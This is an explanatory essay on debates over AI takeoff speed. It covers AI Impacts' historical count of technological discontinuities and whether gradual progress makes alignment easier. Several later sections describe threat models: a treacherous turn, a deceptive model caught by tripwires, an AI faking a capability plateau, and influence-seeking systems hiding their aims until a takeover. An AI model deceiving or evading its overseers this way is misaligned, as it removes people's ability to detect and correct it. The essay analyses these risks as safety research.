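Christiano disputed the history, replying that growth in Europe was already unusual by 1700 and that individual countries showed this better than the world total. Britain's population grew by about 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500, which was fast by earlier standards, and by 0.39% a year between 1500 and 1700. He said the present-day equivalent sounded like American output doubling in fifteen years and then again in seven, with things becoming clearly crazy during the second doubling. That would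 not surprise him, and if Kokotajlo had this in mind, he was not sure they disagreed. Kokotajlo accepted that output in the leading countries was a better measure than world output, and that the example supported him less than he had thought. He still thought a larger gap between the loss of control and economic growth was plausible.

According to Kokotajlo, Christiano also argued in conversation that AI products would have much shorter development cycles than earlier technologies. Developers could then deploy a system and speed up the economy in the months or years before a substantially better one existed. This is a good answer to the worry about slow factories and slow adoption, but it helps less if the most capable systems are never sold, or if an AI needs very little production to achieve its goals.

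Kokotajlo proposed judging a takeoff by conditions in the years before the first likely point of no return. He asked whether there would be warning shots (visible failures that people survive), whether the people in charge would understand the risk, whether many different AI systems would exist, whether power would be spread among several actors, and whether the world would already be changing in strange ways. These conditions lack a threshold as clear as a four-year doubling of world output, but they bear more directly on whether people get any practice at alignment. Smooth growth in world output doesn't guarantee any of them.

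## How often has technology jumped?

The 2018 arguments against a sudden takeoff relied heavily on the claim that large jumps in technology are rare. Grace's group had verified only a handful of cases by then. It finished the full count in April 2020 and reported it in AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a page the group had started five years earlier.

### How to measure a jump

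AI Impacts measured a jump by how many years early it arrived. In its example, a technology has reached 600 units and is improving by two units a year. Five years later, a new development takes it to 800. Gaining those 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took only five, so this is a 95-year discontinuity. For a trend that grew by a steady percentage, AI Impacts counted years of growth at that percentage instead.

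The researchers called a discontinuity substantial if it equalled at least ten years of earlier progress, and large if it equalled at least a hundred. They called it robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point fell well outside any plausible continuation. They used their own judgement about robustness to set aside jumps that might only reflect noisy or sparse data.

The size of a discontinuity depends on the earlier rate of progress as much as on the new achievement. If the technology in the example had been improving by 40 units a year, 800 would have been exactly on trend. A modest advance in a slow-moving field can therefore be a larger discontinuity than a spectacular advance in a fast-moving one.

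Identifying a jump also requires deciding what the old rate of progress was. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers treated progress as linear or exponential unless it was very clearly something else. If progress seemed to have entered a faster phase, they started a new trend at the third point. Two surprising advances in a row could both count as jumps, but after that they expected fast progress.

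### What the count found

The investigation covers 21 case studies and 38 trends, though the text of Grace's April 2020 post gives 37. The researchers found 88 substantial discontinuities, of which 39 were large and 14 were both large and robust. Those 14 occurred in 12 of the trends (32%) and came from ten events, since one event can cause a jump on several measures. Grace (2020) described all ten in *Discontinuous progress in history*.

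| Event | Date | Measure | Years ahead of the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Ship size | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
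| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Length of a bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of sending a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| YBa2Cu3O7, a ceramic | 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

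Large robust jumps made up 1.4% of new data points but contributed about 14% of the total progress in an average trend, because each jump was much larger than an ordinary step. Suppose a technology advances by one unit in each of 99 steps and by 16 units in one more. That jump is only 1% of the steps, but it spans about 14% of the levels the technology passes through.

The 1.4% figure is the closer analogue for whether the next AI system will be a jump, while 14% is closer for whether AI will pass some particular level, such as human ability, in the middle of a jump. The average trend had about a 0.1% chance per year of a large robust jump. AI Impacts also gives a rate of around 0.02% a year across all the years of every measure, but that figure depends heavily on how many ancient centuries with poor data one includes.

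### Nuclear weapons

People often cite nuclear weapons as an example of a sudden jump. The usual measure of an explosive is how many kilograms of TNT it takes to match one kilogram of it. Chemical explosives went from about 0.5 to 2 on this scale over roughly a thousand years. In 1945, the nuclear bomb Fat Man reached about 4,500.

A fourfold gain in a thousand years is one doubling every 500 years. Going from 2 to 4,500 takes about eleven doublings, so on these round numbers the bomb arrived about 5,600 years ahead of the trend. With more exact data, AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts the jump at around 7,000 years. The researchers also tried a straight line and an exponential curve that left out early gunpowder, and both still gave more than 3,000 years. The exact number means little, but the jump was huge however one draws the earlier trend.

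Yudkowsky had used the nuclear chain reaction as a model of how AI might suddenly take off. AI Impacts doubted that the chain reaction directly caused the jump in explosive power. Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, pointed instead to the physics of energy storage. By weight, nuclear energy is typically about a hundred thousand times greater than chemical energy, and even the weakest nuclear store holds about a thousand times more than the strongest chemical one, so engineers had nothing in between to build. In 2020 Grace added that people understood the possibility late, when it was already worth a huge effort, and that the Manhattan Project spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. The bomb is therefore a good precedent for AI if general intelligence works on a different principle from earlier AI, with nothing useful in between, but we can't learn from the history of explosives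 whether it does.

The jump also seems to disappear when the measure is explosive power per dollar. In 2014 dollars, TNT cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920. An additional early atomic bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, and the average was about $111,000 including the cost of the whole programme. These figures are shaky because the TNT price covers only the explosive material, and the price of an additional bomb comes from a pilot who said just before take-off that the bomb had cost about $25 million. Still, AI Impacts found no clear sign that early nuclear weapons were cheaper per unit of explosive power.

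This fits the 2018 argument that investment smooths out value for money even when a technical measure jumps. But it is less reassuring about the consequences, because dollars per ton leaves out the immediate military advantage of being able to destroy a city with one aircraft.

### Crossing the Atlantic

The first non-stop transatlantic flight shows how steady progress can produce a jump. Passenger liners had been getting gradually faster for about eighty years. The Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane could reach about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the ocean at that speed, it would have been only six years ahead of the ships. But it could fly only a few hundred feet, and the crossing was about 1,600 miles.

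Aeroplanes gained both speed and range between 1903 and 1919, but the gains in speed did not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until planes could fly that far. In 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the crossing in a modified bomber at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. AI Impacts counted this as a jump of 351 years of progress in passenger travel. However, it found only one jump of more than ten years in airspeed records from 1903 to 1976, a 19-year jump in 1956.

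Intercontinental missiles followed the same pattern. A ballistic missile has no power for most of its flight, so it must start out fast enough to cover the distance. Grace calculated that the shortest Atlantic crossing would require about 7,000 knots, ignoring air resistance and the curvature of the Earth. The first missile with enough range therefore had to be far faster than any aircraft of the 1950s. She noted that someone tracking the rise in rocket speeds could plausibly have forecast the jump.

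These cases give some support to the threshold arguments that AI Impacts had doubted in 2018. Many people wanted to cross the Atlantic quickly, so crossing speed was a meaningful measure, and it jumped suddenly even though the underlying improvements were gradual. The jump was predictable because engineers knew how wide the Atlantic was. Nobody knows the corresponding threshold for AI, so a smooth trend in AI performance gives less warning of a jump than a smooth trend in aircraft range did.

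The size of a jump can depend heavily on the exact task. The first transatlantic telegraph cable took 16 hours to transmit 98 words. For a message of 140 characters, that was more than two thousand years of progress at the earlier rate, but a ship was faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words.

### Chess and image recognition

Neither of the two AI trends in the investigation contains a ten-year jump. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* uses ratings from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which plays programs against one another in thousands of games. The best program's rating rose in a nearly straight line from 1984 to 2018. The only visible bump, in 2008, amounted to four years of progress. (The group's 2018 page on AGI dated the bump to 2007 and put it at a bit over five years.) Part of the bump came from the association moving some programs to faster computers at the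 same time as a strong new version of the program Rybka appeared.

Chess is useful evidence because computers overtook the best human in the middle of this period. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and the Swedish ratings show no jump around then. But they rate programs on standard hardware, so we can't use them to judge whether Deep Blue, a special-purpose machine, was ahead of the trend.

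The evidence from image recognition is much thinner. AlexNet, a neural network, won the 2012 ImageNet competition, in which programs label photographs. It mislabelled 16.4% of the images, while every team in the previous two years had mislabelled at least 25%. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts AlexNet three years ahead of the trend by the raw error rate, four by its logarithm and six by its reciprocal.

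The competition had started only in 2010, so the trend was a line through two points, and AI Impacts acknowledged that its shape was entirely ambiguous. The raw error rate also limits how large a jump can be. If AlexNet was three years ahead of the trend after one year, its gain equalled four years of progress, at a little over two percentage points a year. A substantial discontinuity of ten years would have needed eleven years of progress at once, about 25 points, which would have left almost no errors, so AlexNet could hardly have produced one on this measure. The other two measures don't have this limit, but they rest on the same two earlier points. AlexNet's result is therefore weak evidence that the deep learning breakthrough was gradual.

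### Which trends, and which measures

AI Impacts began with about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped. Some came from questions on Facebook and Quora, and others from image searches for abrupt graphs. The group also advertised for examples, offering between $50 and $500 for strong ones, according to Discover. It then looked for measures that seemed likely to contain jumps and had usable data. When it described its methods, it had not yet examined or finished about fifty of the suggestions.

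A sample like this should contain far more jumps than technology in general, so AI Impacts treated its results as an upper bound on the frequency in similar trends. The bound is loose because some errors could have made the researchers undercount jumps. They followed some trends for only short periods, and they could not count a jump as robust if the data before it were poor. For instance, the price of books in England dropped sharply after the printing press. But it seems to have dropped about as much when paper replaced parchment, and the record was too short and doubtful for them to conclude much.

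How large a technological jump appears can depend heavily on the curve fitted to the earlier trend. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which put it some 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend. AI Impacts estimated that trend from the size of British warships, which had grown more like a hyperbola, a curve that heads towards infinity at a fixed date. Against a hyperbola, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years early, and the many jumps in warship size disappear. But the hyperbola also implied arbitrarily large ships by the late 1860s, and Grace reported that it apparently took forty years for anyone to build a ship larger than the *Great Eastern*.

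The type of measure also made a large difference. The 16 trends in product features, such as the size of a ship or the height of a building, averaged 4.6 substantial discontinuities each, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. Many of the feature jumps happened because someone chose to build something extreme. The *Great Eastern* never filled its holds and lost money for years. The Paris Gun could send a shell 25 miles up, against a previous record of about one mile. The German army wanted it mainly to frighten Parisians. Its shells were small, and it could hardly hit a target smaller than a city.

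This pattern broadly supports Christiano's view that progress is smoother on whatever people are working hard to improve. AI Impacts saw a hint of this in the Atlantic records, which advanced in small steps while shipping lines were competing for them. The support is limited, though, because only three of the trends were meant to measure overall value. None of them showed a jump, but they were also the hardest to measure, so the researchers could easily have missed one. Grace also still listed the effect of effort on jumps as an open question.

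Grace also noticed that jumps tend to come with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in rate, and in fourteen of those fifteen, at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 discovery and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. She called the pattern a quick observation that needed checking. If it holds, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect unusually fast progress afterwards, and people would have less time to adjust than they would expect from the size of the jump alone.

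### How rare is "rare"?

In its 2018 arguments about AGI, AI Impacts called the base rate of large discontinuities "extremely low". It had verified around five examples and knew of several other likely ones, but had not finished the investigation. Two years later, Grace wrote that jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not that common. She had taken the difficulty of finding good examples as a sign that there were few. The group later received better suggestions and found jumps where it had not particularly been looking.

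AI Impacts kept the phrase "extremely low" when it updated the 2018 page in May 2020, a month after the full count. A chance of 0.1% a year sounds extremely low, but a third of the trends contained a large robust jump at some point, which sounds less rare even allowing for a sample chosen for jumpiness. The full count still favours gradual progress as the default, though it is weaker evidence against a jump in AI than the early description suggested.

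One reader who returned to Grace's post about two years later was surprised by how many jumps it contained. The reader had come to remember it as finding almost none, with nuclear weapons as a doubtful exception.

### A less selective sample

In *Added techprior database*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere (2020) estimated how common jumps are in technology generally by examining fifty technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology. The list's editors presumably did not have jumps in mind. He judged that 19 of the technologies had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had not. He called 12 of the discontinuities big, which is 24% of the fifty technologies.

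Sempere worked quickly, mostly from Wikipedia articles, and used his own judgement instead of data. He suspected that his interest in jumps led him to see too many of them. His judgements can be partly checked against those of AI Impacts, which had already studied eight of the fifty technologies. Sempere thought seven of the eight had plausibly had big jumps, but AI Impacts found discontinuities in only three, all large and robust. He had assumed that a more careful study would confirm about a third of his 12, or four technologies in fifty, and he rounded this up to a 10% chance that a given technology ever has a large robust jump.

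Sempere then counted how many years each technology with a big jump, except printing, took to reach it, starting from 1750 or from the technology's beginning if that was later. The average was 88 years, or roughly a 1% chance per year. Together these figures imply about a 0.1% chance per year for a technology picked at random. That matches the AI Impacts average, but partly by luck, because the two samples cover very different periods and use different standards. For AI, Sempere raised his estimate of the chance of a large robust jump at some point to perhaps 30%, and said he had no principled method for the adjustment.

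A commenter accepted 24% as a reasonable chance of a big jump somewhere in a field's history, but thought a jump around human-level AI was much less likely. It would have to happen in one particular part of that history, and decades of work on AI should already have used up many of the easy discoveries that could cause a jump. The commenter also disputed several cases. Aviation, for example, jumped from no powered flight to some, but the first aeroplane had little immediate effect on anything people cared about. AI Impacts set aside such first appearances for much the same reason.

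Another reader rejected the whole exercise, arguing that with enough hindsight somebody can find a measure on which even the Industrial Revolution looks continuous. This reader preferred to ask whether the effects were sudden for other large groups and for the way they made decisions. European ships may have improved steadily, but the Aztecs did not experience them that way. Sempere replied that he had not been explaining jumps away. He had counted wartime radar as a big discontinuity, even though it improved through many versions, because it improved so fast. The objection is still a good reason not to use such counts to reassure anyone, since steady improvement helps only the people who are watching it and understand where it is going.

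### Before and after a major advance

Rick Korzekwa, one of the main researchers on the AI Impacts investigation, later described some patterns in how major advances happen, though he had not tested them rigorously. The most relevant is that the first version of a new technology is almost always terrible, because the easiest way to reach a milestone is to sacrifice everything else. For example, the bomber that first crossed the Atlantic gave up practical uses such as carrying bombs. Similarly, Theodore Maiman built the first laser while his rivals worked on designs that had clearer practical value but were harder to get right.

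If AI followed this pattern, even a jump to a new kind of system would first produce something clumsy. Nuclear weapons are Korzekwa's clearest exception. The Manhattan Project had to work fast and in secret with extremely scarce materials, so its scientists solved many of the practical problems before they tested anything. In reply to a critic, Korzekwa estimated that the enriched uranium in the Hiroshima bomb was worth something like a billion dollars, which was a strong reason not to use it on a crude prototype. Another attempt at building a laser, by comparison, was cheap. On this account, the first version of a technology is most likely to be dangerous when early attempts are expensive, and Korzekwa thought the nuclear case should make people more worried about AGI.

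He also found that progress often speeds up once the first version exists. In less than ten years, nuclear weapons went from large devices of about 25 kilotons to artillery shells of 15 kilotons and bombs of 25 megatons. A poor first version may therefore give people only a short time to prepare. Computer hardware, by contrast, kept improving at a remarkably even pace as the underlying technology changed.

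Major advances also tended to follow a period of fast but less famous progress. Lasers came 15 to 20 years after the Manhattan Project developed explosive flashes brighter than any earlier lamp. Korzekwa admitted that this pattern might reflect only the general acceleration of technology between 1700 and 2000. Experts often disagreed about what would work until somebody did it. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, insisted it was suitable only for surface infections, while Howard Florey and Ernst Chain went on to develop it as an injection. If that is typical, disagreement among AI researchers is poor evidence that a major advance is still far away.

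Korzekwa drew his examples largely from the search for jumps, and he agreed that a reader's objection to this was basically right. His patterns also assume that a technology has a recognisable first version, which AI may never have.

### Jumps in world output

Christiano defined a slow takeoff by world output, and his definition can be applied to the past by changing the time scale. In AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), the researchers looked for times when output doubled in some number of years without ever having doubled before in four times as many. They found two:

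- **10,000 to 4000 BC.** Output doubled in 6,000 years, and there is no record of an earlier doubling within 24,000. At the rate of growth just before this period, a doubling would have taken about 45,000 years. Farming began around 9000 BC.
- **4000 to 3000 BC.** Output doubled in 1,000 years, having never before doubled within 4,000.

The estimates for such early dates are sparse and uncertain, and AI Impacts was less sure of the first case. The second case would no longer count if output had already doubled within some 4,000-year stretch before 4000 BC, and with so few data points, such a doubling could easily go unnoticed.

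Every doubling of world output since 3000 BC, including during the Industrial Revolution, seems to have come after a doubling that took at most four times as long. Hanson had treated both farming and industry as jumps to a much faster mode of growth, but by Christiano's test the shift to industry was a slow takeoff.

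## Why does continuity make alignment look more tractable?

If AI becomes powerful through many modest improvements, developers get to work with weaker systems before they build dangerous ones. Many researchers concluded that alignment would therefore be easier than it had looked in 2008. The argument has several steps:

1. AI systems of intermediate ability exist before any system is strong enough to take over.
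2. Some of these systems are misaligned and cause harm that people can see and survive.
3. Developers notice the problem and work out its cause.
4. They correct the cause, instead of hiding the symptom and releasing the system again.
5. The correction still works on stronger systems, perhaps because the weaker ones help with the research.

Continuity guarantees only that intermediate systems will exist. They may not fail visibly, as in the treacherous turn scenario. Whether developers notice a problem and correct its cause depends on their skill, their incentives and competitive pressure. A correction that works on one set of systems may also not generalise to different ones.

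Suppose the intermediate systems certainly exist, and each of the other four steps has a 90% chance of succeeding for a particular problem. All four then succeed only about 66% of the time. But if developers fail to correct the problem in one system, they may meet it again in the next. With three independent tries, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 96%. Much of the appeal of iteration comes from these repeated tries, but a major weakness is that they may not be independent. If competition makes a laboratory hide a symptom once, the laboratory will probably hide it again next time.

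### Catching a clumsy deceiver

In *Continuity Assumptions* (2022), the alignment researcher Jan Kulveit argued that beliefs about continuity underlie many disagreements in AI safety, including ones that seem to have little to do with takeoff speed. He compared a step function, which jumps from one value to another, with a very steep slope. They look the same from a distance, but the slope has points partway up. In AI, these points would be systems that are somewhat superhuman in one field but still bad at planning to kill everyone.

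In Kulveit's example, developers train a large model with roughly the methods of 2022 and test it throughout training on "tripwires", tasks that give it a chance to deceive them or to attempt a treacherous turn. If progress is continuous, a model that is very bad at deception won't become lethal in a single training step. At some point the developers would have a model that tries to deceive them and, in his words, "sort of sucks at it". They could then stop training, try out alignment ideas on a system that actually has the problem, and show the results to people who had doubted the danger.

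The tripwires address the fear that alignment has to work on the first try. Kulveit thought continuity also helped with the problem of aligning something much smarter than yourself. People could align a system about as capable as themselves and then try to set things up so that its successors stay aligned. He said only that continuity makes this "at least hypothetically possible".

One commenter tested the argument with a deliberately extreme case. Someone invents a new learning algorithm tomorrow, and it reaches the level of a preschool child in the first 24 hours and superintelligence in the next 24. It passes through every level on the way, but the commenter didn't see how that would help anyone. Kulveit replied that the developers choose whether to continue training past the human level, and that sensible ones would notice and stop. They might have the necessary oversight because people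 had learned from an earlier, smaller AI disaster that the technology was dangerous.

Kulveit is right that a continuous path lets developers stop partway. But they can only do so in time if their tests are fast enough. If the tests take a day to run, developers would get only one result before superintelligence. His reply also assumes that people have already suffered a disaster and learned from it, which is part of what the argument is meant to show.

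Another commenter suggested that a misaligned AI might pretend to plateau around human level until it had become much stronger. Its first attempts at faking should be clumsy too, but to catch them, developers have to be running the right tests at the time, and they don't know in advance when that will be.

### The optimists of 2019

In 2019 AI Impacts interviewed five researchers who were relatively optimistic about advanced AI: Christiano, Hanson, Rohin Shah, Adam Gleave and Ernest Davis. Bergal's *Takeaways from safety by default interviews* (2020) reported that all of them seemed to expect a takeoff without discontinuities. Their optimism often rested on both this expectation and the belief that people would fix problems as they found them. Because AI Impacts had sought out optimists, the interviews help explain this reasoning but can't show how common it was.

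Shah, then a PhD student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, made the argument most directly in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, where he called gradual takeoff his biggest reason for optimism. He thought AI systems would probably fail in less serious ways before they failed in ways that caused extinction, and that people would learn from the earlier failures. He could hardly imagine a misaligned AI causing extinction without deceiving people, and he would be very surprised if AI caused extinction before anyone had caught a system deceiving people in a less serious case.

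Shah knew that others would dispute his claim that developers would fix the underlying problem, and he gave fairness as an example. Once people noticed that AI systems could be unfair, researchers did a great deal of work on fairness. Companies kept using the systems in the meantime, which Shah thought was correct because the benefits outweighed the harm. The example is good evidence that researchers respond to visible problems, but weaker evidence about dangerous systems, because developers might have to stop using a profitable product until they understood what was wrong with it.

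Bergal identified this as a major disagreement with MIRI. As she understood it, MIRI's researchers expected developers to have incentives to patch a failing system and release it again. She also noticed that many of the optimists' reasons were not particularly technical, and thought economists or sociologists might be better placed to judge some of them. Shah said that case studies of how people had handled earlier technologies could change his mind.

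In an exchange reproduced under Bergal's post about the interview, a colleague raised the possibility that developers might notice deception early and sincerely but wrongly believe they had fixed it. Shah answered that after a few such failures, developers would at least expect more of them. The colleague replied that the AI would also be getting smarter, and that only one person in charge of a large team had to make the mistake. Shah thought the shareholders, governments, laws and colleagues that constrain such a person made the scenario less likely, but agreed that they didn't rule it out.

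Continuity also made Shah less worried about competition. If capabilities improve gradually, a developer who moves a little faster gets only a little more power, and there is no point at which anyone has won. Racing then brings a small gain but increases the risk of extinction, which would kill the racers too. A commenter objected that even the largest countries would suffer less than half of the deaths in a global catastrophe, and that most of the loss would fall on future generations, so governments would take less care than they should. Shah agreed, and said this was why he worked on alignment.

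Shah had another reason to think corrections would carry over to stronger systems. He expected AI systems to become easier to understand as they improved, because concepts such as agency, cause and deception are useful to any mind that models the world. This might hold for systems up to about ten times as intelligent as people, and those systems could then help align the next ones. His colleague pointed out that an honest AI also needs a concept of deception, so finding the concept inside a network doesn't show how the AI intends to use it. Shah later wrote in his newsletter that this argument and his point about racing would be quite weak if takeoff were discontinuous.

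Gleave, who was at the same centre, thought AI was advancing through more computation rather than fundamental insights and saw little reason to expect a jump. Without a jump, he doubted that an AI starting with no resources or legal protections could fight all of humanity. He gave about a 10% chance that alignment was as hard as it is in a caricature of MIRI's view, where any design not built on mathematical principles is unsafe. According to AI Impacts' summary, he gave a 20–30% chance that people would almost certainly solve alignment by default. That leaves 60–70% for the cases in between, where additional work could matter a great deal.

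Yet he had much less confidence in AI researchers than Shah did. He expected them to solve safety problems eventually, but not as far in advance as he would have liked. He thought the field seemed almost obsessed with flashy results, and he compared it unfavourably with aeronautical engineering, where even careful engineers have accidents with their first systems.

Hanson also expected gradual progress, but he concluded that most safety work should wait, because effort achieves more once the problem is clear or there is a concrete design to work on. For now, he wanted perhaps a hundred people to pay attention to the problem. That position is reasonable if dangerous AI is centuries away, as he thought likely, but much harder to justify if gradual progress produces it soon.

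### Christiano's saving throws

Christiano estimated that AI risk reduced the expected value of the future by about 10%, and that a concerted effort by longtermists (people who give great weight to the distant future) could bring this down to 5%. A 10% chance of losing everything and a certain loss of a tenth would both reduce expected value by 10%, so the figure isn't a probability of extinction. On the podcast AXRP in 2021, he guessed that failing to align AI made the future "10% or 20% worse" in expectation.

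Some of his optimism did not depend on takeoff. He thought very few problems could each reduce the future's value by a tenth, because a hundred independent problems of that size would leave less than one part in 30,000 of it. He also thought developers would obviously be trying to build AI that does what they want. He then considered the two main arguments for doom: the treacherous turn, and the lack of a precise enough idea of good behaviour to select for it.

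In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, Christiano called the ways these arguments could fail "saving throws". There might be no serious problem, a modest effort might handle it, or people might agree not to build the dangerous systems. Any one of these would be enough. For example, if three independent saving throws each had a 50% chance of working, all three would fail only one time in eight.

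A sudden takeoff would make the saving throws much less independent, because solving the problem with modest effort and agreeing not to build dangerous systems both require time and evidence, which a jump could remove. If that left only the chance that there was never a problem, the risk in this invented example would rise from 12.5% to 50%. So continuity can greatly affect an estimate like Christiano's even though it isn't one of the saving throws.

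Paul Christiano expected to learn more as systems improved. For example, an AI that attempted a treacherous turn but failed to cause a catastrophe would be evidence for the pessimists. He also wanted to see how deceptive AIs respond to simple oversight, according to *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems* (Bergal, 2019). He did not infer from AI researchers' lack of concern in 2019 that they would stay unconcerned near human-level AI, because he thought good evidence for confident pessimism did not yet exist.

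### What Shah's figures imply

Shah put about 90% on advanced AI not causing an existential catastrophe without extra intervention by longtermists. He gave about a 70% chance of doom if AI went from below human level to vastly above it within a week. He did not give a probability for such a jump, and said only that gradual takeoff was much more likely, but his two figures together imply a probability of at most about 14%.

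Let p be the chance of a jump and r the risk if progress is gradual. Then 0.70p + r(1 − p) = 0.10. Since r can't be negative, p can be at most 0.10/0.70, or one in seven. For smaller values of p, the equation gives the remaining risk:

| Assumed chance of a jump | Contribution of jumps to the 10% risk | Risk if progress is gradual |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 points | 10% |
| 5% | 3.5 points | about 7% |
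| 10% | 7 points | about 3% |
| 14.3% (one in seven) | 10 points | 0% |

A jump would be about ten times as dangerous as the gradual path, but at a 5% chance it accounts for only about a third of the total risk. Someone who accepted both conditional risks (70% and about 7%) but gave a jump a 50% chance would put the overall risk at about 38%. A disagreement about takeoff alone could therefore turn Shah's view into a very pessimistic one.

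Shah did not intend the numbers to be relied on this heavily. In the comments under Bergal's post, he wrote that at another time of day he might have said 80% or 95% instead of 90%, though probably not 70% or 99%. He trusted his 70% figure for a sudden takeoff even less, because he didn't know what such a world would look like. The 90% also covered only AI systems that work against humans in pursuit of other goals, which left out misuse, for instance. And he was imagining that the AI safety field vanished while its existing work and other conscientious AI researchers remained.

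He later thought that discontinuous takeoff should perhaps add another five percentage points, so his original 10% may not have fully counted it. If the 10% left it out entirely, the extra five points would imply about a 7% chance of a jump (0.05/0.70). With a total risk of 15%, the upper limit on that chance rises from one in seven to about one in five. The arithmetic shows how continuity supported his optimism, but not how likely he thought a jump was.

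### Two programmes that need small steps

Christiano's main research programme at the time, iterated distillation and amplification, relied by design on gradual progress. It starts with a person and a weak AI. In the amplification step, the person breaks a hard question into easier ones and gives these to many copies of the AI. This team is slower than a single copy but can answer harder questions. In the distillation step, developers train a new AI to produce the team's answers quickly. The person then works with copies of the new AI, and the cycle repeats.

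The overseer is meant to be stronger than the AI under training in every round, even after the AI has become much more capable than an unaided person. This works only if each new AI is a modest improvement, because the team could not judge the answers of a system far more capable than itself. In his replies to comments on *Continuity Assumptions*, Kulveit argued that a working version of the method should slow down and give a warning when capabilities start to rise very steeply. In a truly discontinuous world, it would fail at some unknown step.

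Errors can also build up over many small steps. If each round preserved 99% of whatever made the previous system trustworthy, only about 60% would remain after fifty rounds. So the method also depends on errors staying small or correcting themselves as they pass from one AI to the next.

In one respect, a gradual and widely shared takeoff also makes alignment harder. When many developers advance together, an alignment method that makes AI much slower or more expensive may lose to one that doesn't. In a local takeoff, a safe system that arrives first might not have to compete with anything. According to Bergal, Christiano wanted aligned AIs that could compete with unaligned ones, while MIRI had what she called the less ambitious goal of building one narrow aligned AI without destroying the world.

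In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, imagined AI developing as a growing collection of separate services, such as translation, engineering design and programming. Some of the services would automate AI research. Together, they could eventually do everything people expect of a superintelligence, without any single system pursuing broad goals of its own. People could use some services to check others and decide which new ones to adopt.

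This view depends on useful services arriving before a powerful general agent and staying competitive with it. If one agent suddenly moved far ahead, the services meant to check it would be too weak. Kulveit suggested that services might also reduce the pressure to build such an agent, because people would already have much of the economic benefit. But a commenter on the Shah interview thought that customers want a general intelligence for its ability to do whatever task they ask. If so, firms have a reason to combine the services into something more like an agent, even if progress is gradual.

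### Catastrophe on a gradual path

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes how a catastrophe could happen without a sudden jump in AI capabilities. In its first half, people become very good at getting AI to pursue whatever they can measure. Reported crime, quarterly profits and how satisfied people feel are easier to measure than actual safety, real value and whether people understand their situation. AI systems improve most of these easier measures, so things appear to be going well. But human reasoning gradually loses influence over where society is heading, until people can no longer change course.

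The second half concerns AI systems that seek influence. Training selects systems that perform well, and a system that seeks influence may perform well in order to gain more of it. Such systems could behave usefully as they spread through the economy, until society could no longer manage without them. A shock such as a war or natural disaster might then cause many of them to fail or turn against people at once.

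The argument for iteration fails at a different point in each of these stories. When AI optimises the wrong measure, developers may never see a single, distinct failure. Influence-seeking systems may produce many small failures, but if developers respond by penalising the visible ones, they may select for the systems that hide their aims best. In both stories, people don't learn enough from weaker AI systems, even though they have plenty to learn from.

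Shah raised a similar possibility in his interview, that people might hand more and more of the economy to AI systems that do the work better, until people had little say in it, even if no system ever deceived them. Kulveit went further and argued that humans could end up powerless and unable to understand what was happening even if individual human-level systems were nearly perfectly aligned. He thought continuity made some of these problems harder.

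The moderates therefore agreed with the pessimists that AI could cause a catastrophe. Christiano's estimate still implied that AI was one of the largest threats to the future, and Shah thought the 10% risk he estimated was orders of magnitude higher than acceptable.

### Shah's view six years later

Shah now leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. In an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast, recorded on 4 December 2025 and released in 2026, he said he still thought catastrophic misalignment was unlikely and that ordinary methods would probably prevent it. He spoke for himself rather than for the company.

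His first reason was that the arguments for misalignment show only that it is plausible. For example, developers might accidentally train an AI to deceive them, but they would reward it on tasks lasting perhaps a week or a month. He expected it to learn to get a high score within that time, which is very different from planning to take over the world. He could not rule out that a short-term habit of deception would generalise to longer-term goals, but he didn't think that was the default prediction.

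Shah's other reason, which he had emphasised in 2019, was that he expected people to see many problems in advance and act on them. He was now more explicit, however, that the treacherous turn means safety methods have to keep working after AI becomes powerful enough to take over. In a later 80,000 Hours interview, recorded by Reed in June 2026, the researcher behind the new nonprofit Resolution expected a "phase shift" as models move beyond human intelligence. Shah accepted the difficulty but thought developers could already make progress on underlying problems such as oversight and interpretability.

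Current models' success at following instructions did not reassure him much. He had originally worried about models that make arguments people can't follow or think in ways people can't monitor, and he did not think current models had reached that stage. So his optimism rests more on his expectation that these problems will first appear in a manageable form than on past success.

Shah now uses "continuity" to mean that progress is fairly smooth relative to the computing power and research labour that go into it, rather than to calendar time. If AI multiplied research labour by ten and progress sped up in proportion, a year's worth of advances would take about five weeks. Developers would still build the same intermediate systems, but would have a tenth of the time to study them.

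Shah's answer is to use the same AI labour for safety. He thinks practical alignment research is very similar to capabilities research, so an AI that greatly speeds up one should be able to speed up the other, as long as companies devote computing power to alignment. He is less hopeful about governance, because it needs different skills and its institutions may be unwilling to use AI. Faster alignment research would not give governments more time to understand a warning and act on it.

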